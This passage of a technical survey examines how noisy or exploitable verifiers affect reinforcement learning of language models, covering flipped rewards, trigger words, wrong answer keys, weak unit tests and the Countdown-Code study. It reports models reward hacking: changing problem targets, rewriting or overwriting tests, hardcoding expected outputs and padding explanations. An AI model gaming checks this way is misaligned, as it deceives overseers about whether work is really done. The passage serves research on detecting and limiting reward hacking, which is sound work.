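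If the marks were flipped for the same questions throughout training, this result is stronger than the two-response model would suggest. For those questions *J* would be −1, and the language model should have learned to answer them wrongly. But one set of weights serves all questions, so what the language model learns from the correctly marked 60% can outweigh what it learns from the rest. The theory leaves this out because it treats each prompt separately.

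Llama-3.1-8B did much worse in the same study, collapsing when the researchers flipped 30% of questions, although *J* was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

### Why some runs end lower although *J* is positive

El Mansouri and colleagues flipped rewards for each response separately and found much larger drops in performance than Plesner and colleagues. Without correction, their noisy runs scored 0.2 to 30.7 points lower than the noise-free runs. The following scores are percentages on the MATH benchmark after training with Dr. GRPO.

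| Model | No noise | 10% false positives, 20% false negatives (*J* = 0.7) | 30% false positives, 40% false negatives (*J* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.93 | 39.70 | 34.24 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.76 | 51.01 | 52.56 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.24 | 39.49 | 24.87 |

The training budget explains part of the losses. Every run lasted for a fixed number of passes over the data, and in the two-response model, slower learning alone lowers the score reached within a fixed budget. More training would make up the loss if slower learning were its only cause.

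These runs also used a KL penalty, however, so the point where they settle depends on *J*. Gupta and Joshi give this as the main reason the results need not contradict those of Rad and colleagues, whose claim about the end point applies only without a penalty. If a run with a noisy verifier levels off, a developer would need to weaken the penalty or correct the gradient to find out whether the verifier or the penalty is responsible.

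GRPO usually also clips its updates. An update stops making a word more likely once its probability has risen by a set factor since the model sampled the response, and stops making it less likely once its probability has fallen far enough. Rad and colleagues show that clipping does not affect the average update when steps are small compared with these limits. It does affect the average when steps are larger, because clipping treats rewards and penalties differently at the limit. Plesner and colleagues let a probability rise by 28%. If a word is already 30% more likely than when it was sampled, a positive advantage has no further effect, but a negative one still pushes the word down with full force. If the correct advantage is positive and 10% of groups are inverted, the average push on that word is −0.1 times the correct advantage, compared with +0.8 times without clipping.

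Clipping also limits how far a mistaken reward can move the model, which may be why it helped El Mansouri and colleagues' uncorrected run. Some of the loss in their other runs may therefore come from training without clipping.

None of this explains why Llama-3.2-3B lost almost none of its accuracy at *J* = 0.3 while Qwen3-4B lost more than half under the same noise. Different starting error rates could account for some of the difference, since the speed of learning depends on them, but *J* alone is a poor predictor of how much accuracy a model loses.

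Some of the harm probably comes from the variance of individual rewards. *VIMPO* (2026) tests a method whose updates are not directly proportional to each response's reward. With 25% of rewards flipped, both this method and GRPO got worse, but it still outperformed GRPO on all benchmarks. Its advantage on the hardest benchmark appeared early, in a comparison that covered only the first 200 updates.

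### Gains from uninformative rewards

The theory also predicts that a verifier with *J* = 0 teaches nothing, and at least one well-known result seems to contradict this. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B entirely random rewards, and its MATH-500 accuracy rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi note that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under the same treatment, and that the gains largely vanished on a newer competition benchmark. They list three competing explanations:

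- Clipping may reinforce a habit of code-like reasoning that this model already had and that happens to help it.
- The model may have seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B.
- Strong models may improve for reasons that have nothing to do with clipping, since gains also appeared in some models outside the Qwen family.

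Whichever is right, a rise in accuracy on an old benchmark doesn't prove that the reward was informative. This is a problem for the Qwen experiments above, and it makes comparison with a noise-free run more useful than comparison with the untrained model.

Wrong answer keys are a harder test, and they are not random errors as the theory defines them. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones, which according to Gupta and Joshi were the model's own mistakes. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong keys grew, and even 20% to 30% caused a measurable loss. With every key wrong, right answers earn nothing and *J* is negative, so the two-response model predicts a collapse. But accuracy ended 8.6 points below the run with correct keys on MATH-500, and 11.4 points below on the harder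 AIME problems.

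## Verifier errors that a language model can learn to trigger

The two-response model of random errors assumes that a verifier accepts every wrong response to a prompt equally often. But many verifiers accept one kind of wrong response far more often than the rest, and an average *J* doesn't show this difference. Training can therefore end badly even if *J* starts high, much as two corrupt states were enough to mislead a learner in the 2017 theorem.

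### A loophole in one response out of a thousand

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose a language model answers in one of three ways, one of which is a loophole, a kind of wrong response that the verifier always accepts.

| Kind of response | Starting share | How often the verifier rewards it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30% | 90% |
| Ordinary wrong | 69.9% | 5% |
| Loophole | 0.1% | 100% |

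The verifier rewards 90% of correct responses and (0.699 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 1)/0.7 = 5.1% of wrong ones, so *J* is about 0.85. The replicator equation, which biologists use for competing populations, describes how the shares change:

rate of change of a share = share × (its reward rate − average reward rate)

At the start, the average reward rate is 0.306, so the share of correct responses grows at a relative rate of 0.9 − 0.306 = 0.594 and the share of loophole responses at 0.694. Solving the equation gives the following values, with time in arbitrary units.

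| Time | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Loophole | Average observed reward | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 69.9% | 0.1% | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 98.0% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| 9 | 99.1% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 93.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 0.91 | −0.10 |
| 57 | 50.1% | 0.0% | 49.9% | 0.95 | −0.10 |
| 80 | 9.1% | 0.0% | 90.9% | 0.99 | −0.10 |

Accuracy still rises when *J* is positive and falls when it is negative, but *J* changes during training. Ordinary wrong responses disappear quickly, so by time 9 most of the remaining wrong responses use the loophole. The verifier then accepts wrong responses about as often as correct ones, and accuracy stops rising. The average observed reward never falls, so a developer who watched only that number would see steady progress.

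Correct responses outnumber loophole responses 300 to 1 at the start, but the loophole's reward rate is 0.10 higher, so the two become equally common after ln(300)/0.10 ≈ 57 units of time. Making the loophole ten times rarer at the start only delays this to time 80. The loophole overtakes correct responses here because of the verifier's false negatives, which seem harmless by themselves. If the verifier rewarded every correct response, the ratio would stay at 300 to 1 indefinitely.

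A loophole that is rewarded only half of the time dies out. Its share peaks at 0.11% around time 1, while the average reward is still below 0.5, and falls below 0.01% by time 10.

The equation probably overstates how fast a rare behaviour spreads, because GRPO learns little from responses that the model rarely produces. In a real run, the model might take much longer to find the loophole, or training might end first.

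### Injected errors in arithmetic tasks

Egashira and colleagues tested the effect of verifier errors in real training runs. Their tasks were sums of three to six terms, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these exactly, so the researchers could add chosen errors to the verifier and still measure the true reward at every step. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using four responses per question. With an error-free verifier, both models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

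The researchers added one kind of error at a time:

- Random errors rewarded 20% or 50% of wrong answers, or rejected 20% or 50% of right ones.
- Format errors rejected right answers that contained a common bracket for displayed formulas, or right answers that lacked it.
- Near-miss errors accepted wrong answers within 10% or 100% of the correct value.
- Keyword errors accepted any response that contained a certain word.

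The table shows the percentage of right answers on 500 new questions after training.

| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Random, 50% of wrong answers accepted | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Random, 50% of right answers rejected | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Right answers rejected if they contain the bracket | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Right answers rejected if they lack the bracket | 85.1 | 84.6 |
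| Wrong answers accepted within 10% of the correct value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Any response accepted with the word "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Any response accepted with the word "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, although OLMo3-7B still finished 13.5 points lower when the verifier rejected half of its right answers. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only caused a longer delay. Nearly all right answers went unrewarded at first, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo learned to add text that confused the language detector.

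The near-miss errors and the "Certainly" error led to a plateau. With near-miss errors, the verifier was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly all responses in a group then had the same reward, so their advantages were close to zero and learning stalled. Part of the rise from 20.6% to 64.3% may also come from the model becoming less random rather than from better problem-solving, since the untrained Qwen model already answers 53.3% of the questions correctly when it samples with less randomness.

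The "python" error caused a collapse. The two keywords had different effects because of the behaviour that came with them. In the researchers' examples, a model trained with "Certainly" put the word at the start and then calculated as usual. With "python", it wrote something that looked like a program and made up the program's output. Runs with two other training algorithms and with three random seeds gave similar patterns, as did a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter model.

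### Which triggers do damage

Egashira and colleagues measure how a trigger relates to correct answers by its conditional advantage, which is the average advantage, calculated from the true reward, of the responses that contain the trigger. Suppose half of the responses in every group are right, so right ones have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. If a phrase appears in three right responses and seven wrong ones, its conditional advantage is (3 − 7)/10 = −0.4.

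To see whether this number predicts the outcome, the researchers collected 10,240 responses from the untrained OLMo model and looked for three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They trained one model for each of about 60 such phrases, with a verifier that accepted any response containing it. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Product | Final true reward |
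|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | +0.033 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | +0.011 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | −0.008 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | −0.017 | 0.02 |

Phrases that appeared with right answers became more common as those answers did, and produced a plateau. A phrase that appeared with wrong answers caused a collapse if it was common at the start and faded away if it was rare. In the last run, the model ended up repeating the prompt without answering.

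Gupta and Joshi summarise their result as a loss of accuracy that follows the product of conditional advantage and starting frequency. The four runs support this only if the product's sign is considered as well as its size. The collapse occurred in the run with the most negative product, while both runs with positive products lost more accuracy than the run with a slightly negative product, which lost almost none. Each phrase had a single run, and a time limit stopped 18 runs early. Calculating the product also requires the true reward, so developers who have only the faulty verifier can't use it to check that verifier.

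The starting error rate was a poor predictor of how well models learned. In one test, the researchers halved the near-miss range so that the verifier accepted near misses only above the correct answer, or only below it. This lowered the initial false-positive rate, yet the models ended up worse, probably because the reward now pushed them in one direction. The same error could also ruin training for one model and have little effect on another. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so it never triggered the error and learned about as well as with a perfect verifier.

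The effect on training also depended on how reliably the trigger worked. When the "python" trigger worked 80% of the time, training was much slower, but it no longer ended in complete collapse. The Qwen run moved towards collapse until about step 100, then partly recovered. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the trigger, and learning was only slightly slower than with a perfect verifier. In these runs the verifier accepted every right answer, so a trigger that sometimes failed earned less reward on average than answering correctly. The replicator equation also predicts this.

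### When the loophole pays no more than the right answer

However, the equation does not explain the collapse at 100%. Right answers and "python" responses earned the same reward in that case, so their ratio should have stayed constant. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse this case in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, using a continuous version of policy gradient training. They assume that the verifier accepts all correct responses and some wrong ones, which they call hacks. Let *q* be the share of hacks among accepted responses.

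Each of the three groups (correct responses, hacks and rejected responses) has an average score, which is the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make that group more likely. Moya and colleagues prove that *q* grows exactly when the sum of two terms is positive:

leakage + *q* × (squared distance between the scores of hacks and correct responses)

The second term, the hack bias, is never negative. It increases with *q* if the scores stay the same, so hacks can speed up their own growth. Leakage is positive if the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct ones.

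In the simplest policy, with one parameter for each group, the leakage is −1 and the hack bias is 2*q*. In this case, hacks become more common relative to correct responses only if they already make up more than half of what the verifier accepts. A language model uses the same parameters for all its behaviours, so leakage can take other values. For example, if accepted responses sound more confident than rejected ones, and hacks sound the most confident, training on correct answers will also promote hacks.

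Moya and colleagues also prove that hacks cannot be detected from the training record alone, because prompts, responses, marks and gradients have the same distribution whether all accepted responses are correct or some are hacks. Therefore, no method that uses only this record can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct responses. The argument resembles the mirror-image proof of the no-free-lunch theorem, and the remedy is again information from another source. In their experiments on small bandit problems and a language model, adding a correction based on audits of some accepted responses lowered the share of hacks and raised accuracy. The guarantee for this correction holds only while it is strong enough to outweigh the pressure from the faulty verifier.

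The amount of accurate checking needed varies with the error. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with an error-free one on some of the training steps. When they did this on one step in ten, the runs that had plateaued were only delayed. For the error that caused a collapse, one step in ten only slowed the decline, but one step in two prevented it. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted every response, which made all advantages zero on its steps, so the models learned only from the steps with the error-free verifier.

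### Runs with real verifiers

In the arithmetic experiments, the researchers chose the verifier's errors. Other teams have trained models against verifiers with accidental errors, and some of these models found inputs that the verifiers wrongly accepted. Plesner and colleagues replaced their unit tests with a language model that predicted whether a program would pass each test. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B's true reward peaked at 0.871 and ended at 0.869. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 early in training, then fell to 0.652 while the judge's scores kept rising. The run with real tests peaked at 0.900. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct results, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones. The researchers trained only once with each judge, and they do not claim to know what the model exploited.

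Gupta and Joshi collect several more severe cases:

- Zhao and colleagues trained a model against a language-model judge that was easily swayed by a certain kind of opening. The model's output became the same short phrase in 94.26% of cases.
- Li, Wu and Liu used a judge that answers yes or no. In five of ten runs on mathematics problems, the model's accuracy collapsed, typically within about 170 steps.
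- Agrawal, Liu and Huang rewarded whole responses with a model built to score single reasoning steps. Accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 71.11% to 31.16% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.
- Helff and colleagues used an ordinary program to check answers to logic puzzles, but it tested only part of what the task asked for. The observed and true rewards began to separate at about step 250.

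Li and colleagues also retrained their judge on the inputs it had wrongly accepted. Its average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, and the collapses stopped. A new search still found inputs that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

None of these teams had an exact measure of the true reward for every response, except on simple tasks. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a more complex task with such a measure. A program allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested, and the language model must explain the decision by citing the features that determined it. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so a second program can work out the correct reasons for every decision. The true reward is high when an explanation cites all the features that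 mattered and no others.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with the exact reward and with several weaker verifiers. One weaker verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Adding irrelevant features never lowers that score, and the model learned to pad its explanations. In one example, it cited eight features when three were enough. Its observed reward reached 0.940 while its true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. With the exact verifier, the true reward rose to 0.871, averaged over two runs.

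A verifier that checked only whether the model had named the right decision failed in a different way. The model nearly always did, so 137 of the 150 steps gave no learning signal. A language-model judge did no harm in this task, because it ranked the explanations in much the same order as the exact verifier.

Arunkumar and colleagues tried to predict these outcomes before training. They wrote test explanations of known quality and measured each verifier's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counted as half. When a verifier gives only 0 or 1 and explanations are only right or wrong, the selection error equals (1 − *J*)/2, so it carries the same information as *J*. The selection error was 0.504, no better than chance, for the verifier that checked only the decision, and 0.208 for the one that encouraged padding.

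The researchers also needed to know whether a verifier scored explanations too high or too low on average. In the first set of runs, verifiers that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage for the same selection error. When they repeated the experiment with other models and settings, padding lowered the true reward in all ten comparisons, and by more than two standard errors in seven. The size of the loss varied too much for the test to predict it.

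### Wrong answer keys

Some errors are systematic, but no single habit earns a reward on every question. A wrong answer key, for example, rewards a different mistake on each question. Earlier work had suggested that such keys do little damage. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with answer keys that were supposedly all wrong, and the model came within 5% of one trained on correct keys.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* checked 20 of those keys and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had failed to recognise an equivalent form. The paper used language models and manual checks to remove 16.4% of the data, which left 12,769 problems whose keys really were wrong.

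The loss of accuracy grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were. With only wrong keys, the model did no better than one rewarded only for putting an answer in the required format. The wrong keys were easy to match because they were the model's own earlier mistakes, and its average training reward was 149% higher than with correct keys. With random numbers as keys, accuracy was 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's.

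Zhu and Kang also tested the forward correction for noisy rewards when half of the keys were wrong, giving it the true error rates. Neither it nor four other variants consistently beat ordinary GRPO, and all of them stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points behind training on correct keys.

The correction could not work because it used an average *J* for all questions. On a question with a correct key, *J* is 1. On a question with a wrong key, the verifier rejects every right answer, so if 40% of the model's wrong answers match the key, *J* is 1 − 0.4 − 1 = −0.4. If half of the keys are wrong and all questions are equally hard, the overall *J* is 0.3. A correction based on this average treats the rewards as informative on every question and gives every rewarded response the same weight. On questions with wrong keys, it still favours wrong answers that match the key over right answers.

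Accidental human errors led to similar losses. Zhu and Kang found mistakes in 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones. The forward correction did not reliably help here either.

Wrong answer keys still did much less damage than the "python" trigger. One likely reason is that the trigger word works on every question, whereas a mistake that matches one wrong key doesn't carry over to new questions.

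### Unit tests that let wrong programs pass

Weak unit tests have a similar effect, because they accept the same wrong program each time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short programming tasks, rewarding it with either the original tests, about three per task, or about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Everything else was the same, and each version had five runs of 400 steps. Zhang specified the main analysis before collecting the data.

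The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training. On new tasks, scored with the larger test suite, the two versions differed by only 0.20 points, and the upper bound of the confidence interval was 0.75. Training raised scores by only about two to three points on one benchmark and less than two on the other, so a loss of 0.75 would be roughly a third of the gain. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect at this scale, but an effect big enough to matter is still possible.

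The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger suite also barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. The untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake, and on the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs differed from one another. Zhang concludes that the weak tests rewarded mistakes the model already made and did not teach it new ones.

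This happened even though the rewards sometimes favoured only wrong code. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed, every program that passed was wrong. The mistakes rewarded in these groups differed from task to task, which may be why the model did not learn to make them habitually.

A test before training could show where false rewards would occur. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. This count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false rewards during training. The larger suite also makes mistakes. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that it rejected and could confirm only 47.57% as wrong. Two other small models gave similar results, but none of the runs shows what would happen with larger models or much longer training.

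### "Good enough" and "destructive"

Gupta and Joshi point out that two 2026 papers with seemingly contradictory titles studied different kinds of error. Plesner and colleagues' title calls an imperfect verifier good enough, while Zhu and Kang's calls noisy data destructive.

Suppose 20% of the marks are wrong. With the random group inversions that Plesner and colleagues used, every question has a *J* of 0.6, and the errors average out over training. If instead 20% of the answer keys are wrong, most questions have a *J* of 1 and the rest have a negative *J* every time they appear, so more training reinforces the same mistakes. Plesner and colleagues state that their results do not establish robustness to persistent errors.

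The measured losses also differ less than the papers' titles suggest. When 10% of the marks or keys were wrong, Zhu and Kang found a loss of 1.5 points, which lies inside the confidence interval for the 0.6-point loss that Plesner and colleagues found. At 50%, random inversions caused the larger loss, about 30 points, because *J* was zero on every question, while the model in Zhu and Kang's runs could still learn something from the questions with correct keys. The two teams used different tasks and models, so only the rough sizes are comparable.

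Neither paper contains much about triggers that work on every question, where the outcome depends on whether the model finds the trigger at all. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Khalifa and colleagues in which models could overwrite the program that tested their answers. Only two of eight models learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. In a later experiment, the researchers trained six models on examples from another model before reinforcement learning, and 1.2% of those examples contained this kind of cheating. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began to cheat within 100 steps, and their true reward collapsed. The other four, including Llama-3.1-8B, cheated little or not at all.

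## How well the theorems' assumptions fit language-model training

Every theorem on corrupted rewards assumes something about what the learner tries, how much corruption there is, how the errors behave or where the feedback comes from. Four of these assumptions matter most when a language model trains on a verifier's rewards.

| Assumption | Results that use it | What it would mean for a language model |
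|---|---|---|
| The learner explores every state | The 2017 theorem on two corrupt states, majority voting, quantilisation | Training samples every kind of response, including every loophole |
| Few corrupt states, or a small budget *C* | Majority voting, quantilisation, regret bounds for adversarial corruption | False rewards are rare among possible responses, or their total stays small over the run |
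| Fixed, independent error rates | Surrogate rewards, the rule that the sign of *J* decides the direction of learning | The verifier errs as often at the end of training as at the start, and separately on each response |
| Decoupled feedback | Majority voting, decoupled approval | A response has no influence on the errors in its own reward |

### Exploring every state

The learners in the theorem on two corrupt states visit every state, so they are certain to find the misleading one. A language model writes only a tiny fraction of its possible responses, and its earlier training determines which ones. A run with 4,000 problems, eight responses per problem and five passes over the data produces 160,000 responses. A loophole that the model uses once in 10,000 responses would appear about 16 times, so training could reinforce it. A loophole that it uses once in ten million responses would have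 less than a 2% chance of appearing at all.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, compared models in runs of about this size. In their arithmetic game, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, for example 6, 83, 96 and 10 to reach 57. The model receives two program files, one with the numbers, the target and an empty line for the answer, and the other with the test. It returns edited versions of both and earns the observed reward if the returned test passes. It can therefore earn the observed reward by solving the problem, changing the target or rewriting the test. The true reward depends on whether the answer solves the original problem, which a program can check exactly.

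Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one of the two models that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, cheated in about 60% of its responses, always by changing the problem. In one example, it could not reach the target of 57, so it changed the target to 175 and submitted 96 + 83 + 6 − 10. It never rewrote the test, although that would have worked on every problem.

The examples that the other six models trained on before reinforcement learning were about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. The researchers had kept every solution that passed the returned test, including about 190 in which o4-mini had cheated, for example by rewriting the test when it could not find an answer. The two models that cheated most afterwards, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, reached rates of 80% to 90%, and the former nearly always rewrote the test. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero with the same data and settings.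 (Khalifa and colleagues write at one point that all the models learned to exploit the test, which their own result for Llama-3.1-8B contradicts.)

This difference does not hold for Qwen and Llama models in general. Llama-3.2-3B cheated less than 20% of the time after training on the original solutions, but about 80% of the time after training on a smaller set of 2,000 in which at least 5% cheated. At 5%, the smaller set contained 100 cheating solutions, so their share mattered more than their number. Correct examples may also reduce cheating. Qwen2.5-3B cheated about 60% of the time with reinforcement learning alone, but about 19% when it first trained on the set with 95% correct solutions. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in pretraining or later training explain why some models are less likely to learn to cheat, but they did not test this.

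The worst case in the impossibility theorems may therefore never arise, because a model that never writes the cheating response is never rewarded for it. Pretraining also provides information that the no-free-lunch theorem excludes. That theorem allows every possible true reward function, whereas a model that has learned from human writing starts out far more likely to solve an arithmetic problem than to rewrite its test. But GRPO's reward updates depend only on the observed reward, so they don't use this tendency as evidence about the true reward. Pretraining sets only the starting point and, with a KL penalty, a pull back towards it. The protection can disappear quickly, as it did in two models after 190 bad examples.

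The chance of sampling a loophole also depends on the difficulty of the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 finished models as agents that analysed logs, processed data and sped up programs on an isolated computer. Automatic rules flagged exploits such as copying answers from a file meant for the grader or inventing the results of a skipped step. Every model's exploit rate was higher on harder versions of the tasks, even though the same exploits were available. The rate rose from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 13.9% to 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The individual increases are not statistically significant for the models that started near zero, but the pattern across all 13 models is significant. A low exploit rate on easy tasks may therefore rise when training moves on to tasks that the model can barely solve.

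Later training can also change a model's behaviour substantially. DeepSeek-V3 has the same pretraining as R1-Zero, but its exploit rate on the standard tasks was only 0.6%. R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, while V3's later training relied mainly on example responses. Because all of their later training differs, the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The breakdown by task type is less reliable, because it lists rates for V3 as low as 0.4%, when a single exploit in the stated number of runs would give a rate of about 1% for that type.

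### Few corrupt states

In the corrupt reward MDP, the reward depends on the state. A verifier's reward depends on both the prompt and the response, so the closest counterpart of a state is a prompt paired with one complete response. A single flawed task can therefore create many corrupt states. Suppose a faulty test accepts every program that contains a certain line. If the model can vary the rest of the response at only 30 points, with two choices at each, the fault corrupts more than a billion responses (2^30). Majority voting needs more than twice as many observing states as corrupt states, so it is infeasible here.

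The quantilisation bound depends on the share of corrupt states, not their number, so it transfers better. It still does not carry over directly, because it requires high rewards to be common, and nearly all possible responses to a mathematics problem are wrong. A similar method works if the learner picks at random from the responses that the starting model writes and the verifier accepts. In the invented example where one response in a thousand uses a loophole, 88% of those accepted responses are correct, while training on the same verifier ended with 9% of responses correct. With this method, though, the model never improves, and each accepted response takes about three attempts.

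Language-model training also limits the damage because the model can't choose its prompts, whereas the agent in the 2017 constructions leaves good states to settle in a corrupt one. If every task had its own parameters, a flaw in 1% of the tasks could reduce the average true reward by at most one point on a 100-point scale. But a real model uses the same weights for every task, so a habit rewarded in one task can appear in others, and this bound doesn't hold.

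Khalifa and colleagues measured how far such a habit spread. They took the models trained on the arithmetic game and gave them programming problems from HumanEval, a standard benchmark, with up to three tests visible. Another language model judged whether each program that passed the visible tests had cheated. The cheating rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 3% before training on the game and 38% after it. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the rate rose from 4% to 41%. On harder problems from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises, the rates after training were 14% and 10%, respectively.

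On these problems, the models also cheated differently, by writing programs that contained the expected answers to the visible tests, such as a function that returns 6 for one list, 14 for another and 0 for everything else. The researchers conclude that the models had learned a general tendency to exploit tests. This is plausible, but the HumanEval prompts used the same two-file format as the game and stated that the model's score depended on passing the test, so the habit may be tied to that format. The judge's agreement with human annotators was moderate to substantial (Cohen's kappa of 0.60 to 0.81).

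Other flaws do not spread. In Zhang's experiment, weak unit tests accepted wrong programs that differed from task to task, and the model formed no new habit from them. The number of flawed tasks is therefore a poor predictor of the loss, which depends on whether one kind of response exploits many of them. Moya and colleagues derived a condition for hacks to grow that does not include this number either. Gupta and Joshi call the lack of a theory of exploitable errors under GRPO-like training the field's largest gap.

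### A small corruption budget

Whether a permanent loophole fits within a small corruption budget depends on how one counts corruption. Under the count for a weak adversary, such a loophole adds 1 to *C* with every response, whether or not the model uses it, so *C* reaches 160,000 in a run of the size above.

For a strong adversary, *C* counts only the false rewards that the learner receives. It would be close to zero for Llama-3.1-8B in the Countdown runs, but for a model that cheats it would grow in proportion to the length of training. If half of 160,000 rewards are false, a regret bound of √*T* + *C* is about 80,400, or about half of the largest possible regret.

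The assumption fits temporary failures better. If a fault in the grading software lasts for 100 training steps, each with 32 prompts and eight responses per prompt, it can falsify at most 25,600 rewards, however long training continues.

But GRPO lacks the mechanism that the budget theorems rely on. BARBAR, for example, keeps drawing arms that look bad, so it discovers when their rewards recover. GRPO samples a kind of response only as often as the current policy produces it. In the two-response model, with a perfect verifier and a learning rate of 0.2, a policy that the fault has left with 1% right answers needs about 100 updates to return to 50%. From 0.01%, it needs about 1,000. In practice, at 0.01%, fewer than one in 1,000 groups of eight responses would contain a right answer to reinforce.

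### Fixed error rates

A verifier's error rates depend on whose responses it checks. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models on checking one another's solutions without seeing the correct answers. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Youden's index cannot exceed the share of wrong answers that a verifier rejects, so *J* was at most 0.68 for Llama's solutions and 0.17 for Qwen3's. Since the number of trials needed grows with 1/*J*², a learner would need roughly 16 times as many at *J* = 0.17 as at *J* = 0.68.

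Zhou and colleagues examined the solutions to find the cause. Weaker models more often made obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, while stronger models tended to make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it, so their wrong solutions looked sound.

Checkers that have the correct answer show the opposite trend, with more false negatives as models get stronger. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three common rule-based checkers on mathematics answers. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were right. But one checker recognised only 92% of the right answers from two models that write long chains of reasoning, a lower share than for weaker models. On a harder dataset, the share fell to 78%. Stronger models solve more problems with complicated answers, which they can write in many equivalent forms.

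Both studies compare different models at one point in time, so they are indirect evidence about a single model during training. Gupta and Joshi accordingly treat drift as a hypothesis for verifiers that have a reference answer. They do cite two direct measurements for other kinds of reward:

- In one run, the reward was agreement with the model's own most common answer. The accuracy of this reward fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within some 260 steps, while the observed reward kept rising.
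- In another, a weak judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria. Of the criteria it newly marked as met, the share that it marked wrongly grew from 39% to 65% during training. A stronger judge showed no such trend.

In Zhang's runs with weak unit tests, the share of rewarded programs that failed the larger test suite barely changed, so drift is not inevitable.

Developers can also choose the wrong verifier if they rely on error rates measured before training. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a rule-based checker, and the model reached an average of 55.0% on six mathematics benchmarks. When a small language model re-examined the answers that the checker rejected, the average rose to 57.3%. The researchers then trained the small model to verify answers more accurately. On a fixed set of examples that the rule-based checker had not accepted, it recognised 62% of right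 answers, up from 49%, and its precision improved. But Qwen2.5-7B reached only 55.6% with this improved verifier, because it learned to write responses that the verifier wrongly accepted. These are each run's best scores, so they don't show how far a model declined afterwards.

Slow drift in the error rates does not by itself invalidate the theory of random errors. Uncorrected training still moves in the right direction while *J* is positive, and Cai and colleagues' method re-estimates the false-negative rate as the model changes. If a developer corrected for a *J* of 0.68 after *J* had fallen to 0.17, the updates would be four times too small but would still favour right answers. However, if the errors change because the model has found something to exploit, *J* can fall to zero or below, and rescaling the updates can't fix that.

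### Independent errors

The eight responses in a GRPO group answer the same question, so a checker may make the same mistake on several of them. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured this in 24,998 groups of eight responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B to mathematics questions. The correlation between errors in the same group was 0.53. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent observations:

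number of responses / (1 + (number of responses − 1) × correlation)

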